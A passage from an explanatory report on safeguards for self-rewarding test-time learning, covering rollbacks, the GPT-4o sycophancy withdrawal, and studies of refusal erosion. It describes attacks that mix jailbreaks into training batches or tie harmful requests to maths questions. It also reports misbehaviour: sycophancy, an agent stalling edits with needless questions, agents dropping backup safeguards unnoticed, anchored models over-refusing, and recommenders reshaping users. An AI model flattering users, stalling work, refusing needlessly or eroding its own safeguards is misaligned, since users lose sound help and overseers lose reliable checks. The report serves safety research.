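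It is easier to tell when to reset a language model, because a user's batch of questions often has an obvious beginning and end. Most of TTRL's measured gains came from adapting to a fixed batch, so discarding the adapted copy afterwards would lose none of the gain on that batch. But resetting uses more compute, because adaptation starts again from the original model for each task. SERPO, for example, used 10 to 17 processor-minutes per question. Keeping the updates makes sense only if they help with later tasks enough to justify the extra monitoring.

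Discarding the adapted copy doesn't protect the current task either. Wang and colleagues' small model fell to zero accuracy while adapting to a set of 30 problems. A system can reduce this risk by keeping the original model's answers and using the adapted model's answers only if they pass a check.

### A rollback in a deployed product

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained the update before release using several rewards, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this was not self-rewarding test-time learning. But the episode is unusually well documented and shows how a rollback works under pressure.

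According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

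Before release, scores on standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when other measures look good.

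OpenAI could return to the previous version because only one update separated it from the faulty one. Frequent updates would make this harder. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. If a problem took three days to notice, roughly as long as it took with GPT-4o, Cursor might have released about 14 more versions by then, and the most recent ones would all be unsafe to roll back to.

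Frequent releases therefore need a test before each one. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that Cursor releases a new Composer version only if it looks healthy in testing. According to a daily.dev summary, Composer 1.5 users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less. These measures depend on how users react, so, like the GPT-4o trial, they could miss behaviour that users enjoy but that harms them.

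### What a rollback can't repair

Rolling back discards good updates along with bad ones. In Shafayat and colleagues' long training run, restoring the original model would have lost all the accuracy gained before the collapse, while restoring a version from near the peak would have kept most of it. But the version that is best at maths may already have changed in other ways, so the operator needs to run the whole held-out test on it, not just the part that triggered the alarm.

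A rollback also can't undo what people did with the faulty version's answers. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some of them may have acted on its advice before the rollback. Recording which version produced each answer lets an operator warn the people affected and helps keep the faulty version's output, such as code or examples, out of later training data.

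The restored model will probably fail again if it faces the same reward and similar questions. According to Daily.dev's summary, Composer developed a habit in use of putting off edits by asking users unnecessary questions. An older version might not have this habit, but continued training is likely to bring it back if the reward still favours asking over editing.

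## Do the safeguards protect refusals and values as well as accuracy?

Most experiments so far measured accuracy, usually in maths. A vote on maths answers doesn't measure refusals, so a model could become less safe while becoming more accurate.

### Harmful prompts in the batch

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and refusals in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted five small instruction-tuned models to the AMC problems at test time, with 64 votes per prompt and no KL penalty. They also tested each model on three sets of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that drew a response that a separate safety model classified as harmful.

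Adapting to maths alone changed the attack success rate by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set. In the other, Llama-3B on the WildJailbreak set, the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

The researchers then mixed jailbreak prompts into the maths problems, six for every ten problems. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after TTRL, on other prompts from the same jailbreak set.

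| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. Models that mostly refused at first refused more afterward, and Qwen-1.5B, which mostly complied with the Llama artifacts, complied more. But Qwen-0.5B doesn't fit this pattern, because it complied with 74% of the same set at first and with none at the end.

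The way the program counted votes explains both results better. It used the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 17 of 64 responses refuse with the same ending and the other 47 all end differently, the refusal wins with 27% of the vote. Khattar and colleagues say this is why the safe effect was stronger than the harmful one. The gain in safety therefore depended on a detail of the scoring program.

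Maths accuracy suffered in either case. All 15 mixed runs ended below TTRL on maths alone, even though they had 350 steps instead of 250 so that the models would see as many maths problems. Qwen-1.5B finished between 32.3% and 36.0%, compared with 37.7% when trained on maths alone. Llama-3B finished between 18.1% and 21.7%, compared with 31.5%. That was slightly below the 22.0% it scored before any training. Llama-8B fell to zero in one run. Some models picked up stock phrases, and Llama-1B often declared that the answer was 0, much like the model that answered every problem with 1. In an earlier workshop version, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) kept all runs to 250 steps and found a larger loss in one of the same settings, with Qwen-1.5B at 29.6% instead of 35.0%.

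A test with harmless prompts is more worrying for a live service. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions to the maths problems, the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose for all five models, by between 2 points and 16 points (Llama-3B, from 4% to 20%). The researchers suggest that the models were rewarded for following instructions and became more compliant in general. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and a vote on the last token of free text is a nearly meaningless reward.

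An attacker can do more damage by tying a harmful request to a maths question, so that responses that earn the maths reward also comply with the request. After TTRL on such prompts, Llama-8B's attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. But the attack was unreliable. With harmful requests from a different source, Llama-8B's attack success rate rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

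Khattar and colleagues also tried giving no reward when the majority answer was not a number. This worked for Qwen-0.5B when the harmful prompts were separate from the maths, but it failed against the combined prompts, which produce a number.

### Losing refusals without harmful prompts

Longer self-training can erode refusals even when the training questions are harmless. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) gave three small instruction-tuned models 500 steps of ordinary training with two methods, EVOL-RL and Absolute Zero. EVOL-RL combines majority voting with a reward for novelty. In Absolute Zero, the model sets itself coding tasks and learns to solve them. All three models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70% to 75% afterward, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps.

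Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, also found that models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe. They tested two models every ten steps for 200 steps, and safety declined gradually even though the self-generated tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute Zero training.

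Training on a single user's prompt at test time can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) trained models on the text of the user's prompt, without any reward or harmful data, and average attack success within ten attempts rose from 4% to 17%. Discarding the updated weights after each task would not prevent this, because the model has already changed by the time it answers.

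Some agents lose safety behaviour without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent written lessons from its past work, and its refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the lessons only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved safely for about 60 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began handing out refunds too freely. *SEABench* (2026), which also tested agents with fixed weights, counted safety failures in 32% of attempts by self-improving agents and 24% of those by unimproved agents. A complete rollback therefore has to cover an agent's memory and instructions as well as its weights.

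Not all training makes harmful responses more common. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after ordinary training with verified maths or coding rewards and a KL penalty. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. It rose by almost 25 points in models that had learned from worked examples instead.

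Their theory predicts that refusals should survive training if correct responses are as safe as incorrect ones. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and 90% of both the correct and the incorrect ones are safe. Training that makes every response correct leaves the safe share at 90%. If only 85% of the correct responses were safe and 95% of the incorrect ones were, the safe share would fall from 90% to 85%. Prompts that combine a harmful request with a maths question are designed to break this condition, because the responses that earn the reward tend to be the ones that comply.

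When safety and reward are related, Cho and colleagues can prove only a weak limit on how much safety changes. If the penalty weight is very small and the model starts out right half the time, their worst-case bound is uninformative because it allows the share of safe answers to change by up to 100 percentage points.

Their average also hides some losses. It includes maths models that initially gave harmful responses to more than 60% of the prompts in the largest set and so had plenty of room to improve. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was much safer at the start, but its rate of harmful responses on that set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

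The studies have conflicting results on whether harmless maths training erodes refusals. They used different models, methods and harmful prompts, and Khattar and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights at a very low learning rate. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so an operator can't assume that a particular setup will preserve refusals.

### Does distance from the original model predict what it forgets?

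If forgetting depended only on how far a model had moved from its starting point, a KL budget could protect abilities that nobody tests. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found some support for that premise in ordinary training. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with known answers and no KL penalty caused little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning to the same level of skill on the new task caused much more.

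The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts, weighted by the original model's probabilities. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% for a small image classifier. In the classifier, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, so limiting weight changes would be a poorer safeguard.

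Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own responses. Reinforcement learning shifts probability among responses the model already gives, while training on worked examples can pull the model towards text it would rarely write. TTRL also trains the model on its own responses, so it probably shares some of this advantage. The use of the model's own responses may also explain the results of Cho and colleagues better than their KL penalty does, because the penalty's weight was only 0.0001 to 0.001.

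Other researchers found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, so divergence explained only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence usually went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another. Each of its comparisons had only six data points.

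Refusals are a harder case, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model's refusals of such requests fall from 99% to 70%. If we count only whether the model refuses, the divergence on a harmful request is about 0.31 nats. The average over all requests is about 0.0003 nats, far too small to distinguish from ordinary learning.

Liu and colleagues therefore protect refusals directly. They use an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and identify the less than 2% of features that push the model towards refusing harmful requests. During training, a penalty keeps these features close to their values in the original model, while the rest can change freely.

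With this anchor, the models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and gained about as much skill as they did without it. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% with the anchor, compared with 61.2% without it. A separate safety model that penalised harmful responses also slowed the decline in refusals, but it reduced skill more than the anchor did.

The chosen features don't account for all refusals. When Liu and colleagues switched them off in a Llama model, it still refused 48.7% of harmful requests. The anchored models also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so anyone copying the method would have to tune the weight themselves. Nobody has tested the method with TTRL.

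### When the users change

A system that learns in continuous use can drift, and it can also change the people it learns from. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service scored on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The service can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable, either by narrowing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

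The same could happen with a vote. Suppose half the questions a service receives are easy, with 90% agreement among the model's responses, and half are hard, with 40% agreement. The average self-reward is 65%. If frustrated users ask fewer hard questions, so that 90% of the questions are easy, the average rises to 85% even though the model has not improved.

Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to show that whether a system learns to exploit such changes depends on how it learns. In each round, the learner can take an extra half point now or give it up to add a full point to the next round. The researchers trained it only on the current round's reward, so it was supposed to take the half point, and ordinary learners did. Then they trained a population of learners and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These learners often gave up the half point in exchange for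 the full point next round. The reward was the same, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had raised their current reward.

Their second experiment simulated a news service. By design, showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers came back more often the more they liked the top story. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Often only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with selection changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

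Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how strong it would be with real people. TTRL scores each response on its own, so it doesn't directly reward influencing later questions. But an operator who keeps whichever versions get the best live scores adds a selection step much like the one in these experiments. Release tests and rollbacks based on user reactions could therefore favour versions that change their users.

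### What each safeguard could notice

The middle column of the table gives experimental results except where noted. The right-hand column is inference, since none of these experiments tested the seven safeguards on users who change.

| Safeguard | Loss of refusals | Change in users |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty to a frozen reference | Refusals mostly held with verified rewards, but nobody removed the penalty to see whether it mattered | Misses it, because it compares two models on the same prompts |
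| Frozen or separate judge | A separate safety judge slowed the loss; a judge of maths alone should miss it | Misses it, because it scores responses and not who is asking |
| Verified rewards | Refusals mostly held in some runs and fell in others | Misses it, because easier questions also raise the share of correct answers |
| Confidence filter | Untested; a filter for numerical answers stopped only the simplest case | Misses it, because easier questions pass more often |
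| Update budget | Most of the loss can come within 200 steps | Gives the change less time to build up but can't detect it |
| Held-out check | Tests of refusals revealed the losses described here | A fixed set misses it; comparison with recent questions can reveal it |
| Rollback | Untested, but should restore refusals along with the weights | Restores the model but not the users |

Only the held-out check can detect both kinds of change. Its safety questions can reveal a loss of refusals. To detect a change in users, the operator can also run the original model on recent questions. If the original model's agreement rate has also risen from 65% to 85%, the questions have become easier. A school holiday could have the same effect, so to find out whether the system caused the change, the operator could randomly assign some users to a model that never updates and compare what the two groups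 ask after a few months.

A held-out check can also miss the loss of a backup safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that edit their own written rules and keep an edit if it scores well on a batch of tasks. When two safeguards block the same harm, deleting one barely changes the measured harm, so the edit can pass. The loss matters later, when someone uses the same rules with a weaker model. By the same logic, if a service has a separate filter for harmful requests, its operator should test the model's refusals with the filter switched off. Otherwise the filter could hide a decline in refusals until a harmful request gets past it.

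### Should the original values stay fixed?

One reply to these worries is that frozen references and judges already preserve the original values. If a model was acceptable at release, keeping its refusals close to what they were then should keep it acceptable, whatever users reward or the vote selects. The results with anchored refusal features support this, but only for refusals of direct harmful requests.

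But an anchor also preserves a model's faults. Before adaptation, Qwen-0.5B gave harmful responses to 27% of the JailbreakV-28k prompts, and a perfect anchor would have kept that rate unchanged. A model that wrongly refuses medical questions would go on refusing them. One possible fix is to add examples of refusals, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that these reduced unsafe behaviour in agents while making the agents refuse too many harmless requests.

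An anchor also can't adapt to legitimate changes, such as new laws, new dangers, or people changing their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a user, Alice, who gives an assistant instructions and later asks it to ignore them and help her order fast food. Following her first wishes could trap her in preferences she no longer has, but following her latest ones could reward the assistant for having changed them. The paper compares eight ways to decide which preferences should count. Some allow undue influence, while others are so cautious that the assistant should do nothing in many situations.

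An operator can avoid part of the problem by having people decide when to move the anchor, instead of letting the live reward move it. People can correct a known fault in the reference model, test the model and freeze it again. This works for a change in the law or a mistaken refusal, but it doesn't settle which of Alice's wishes the assistant should follow.
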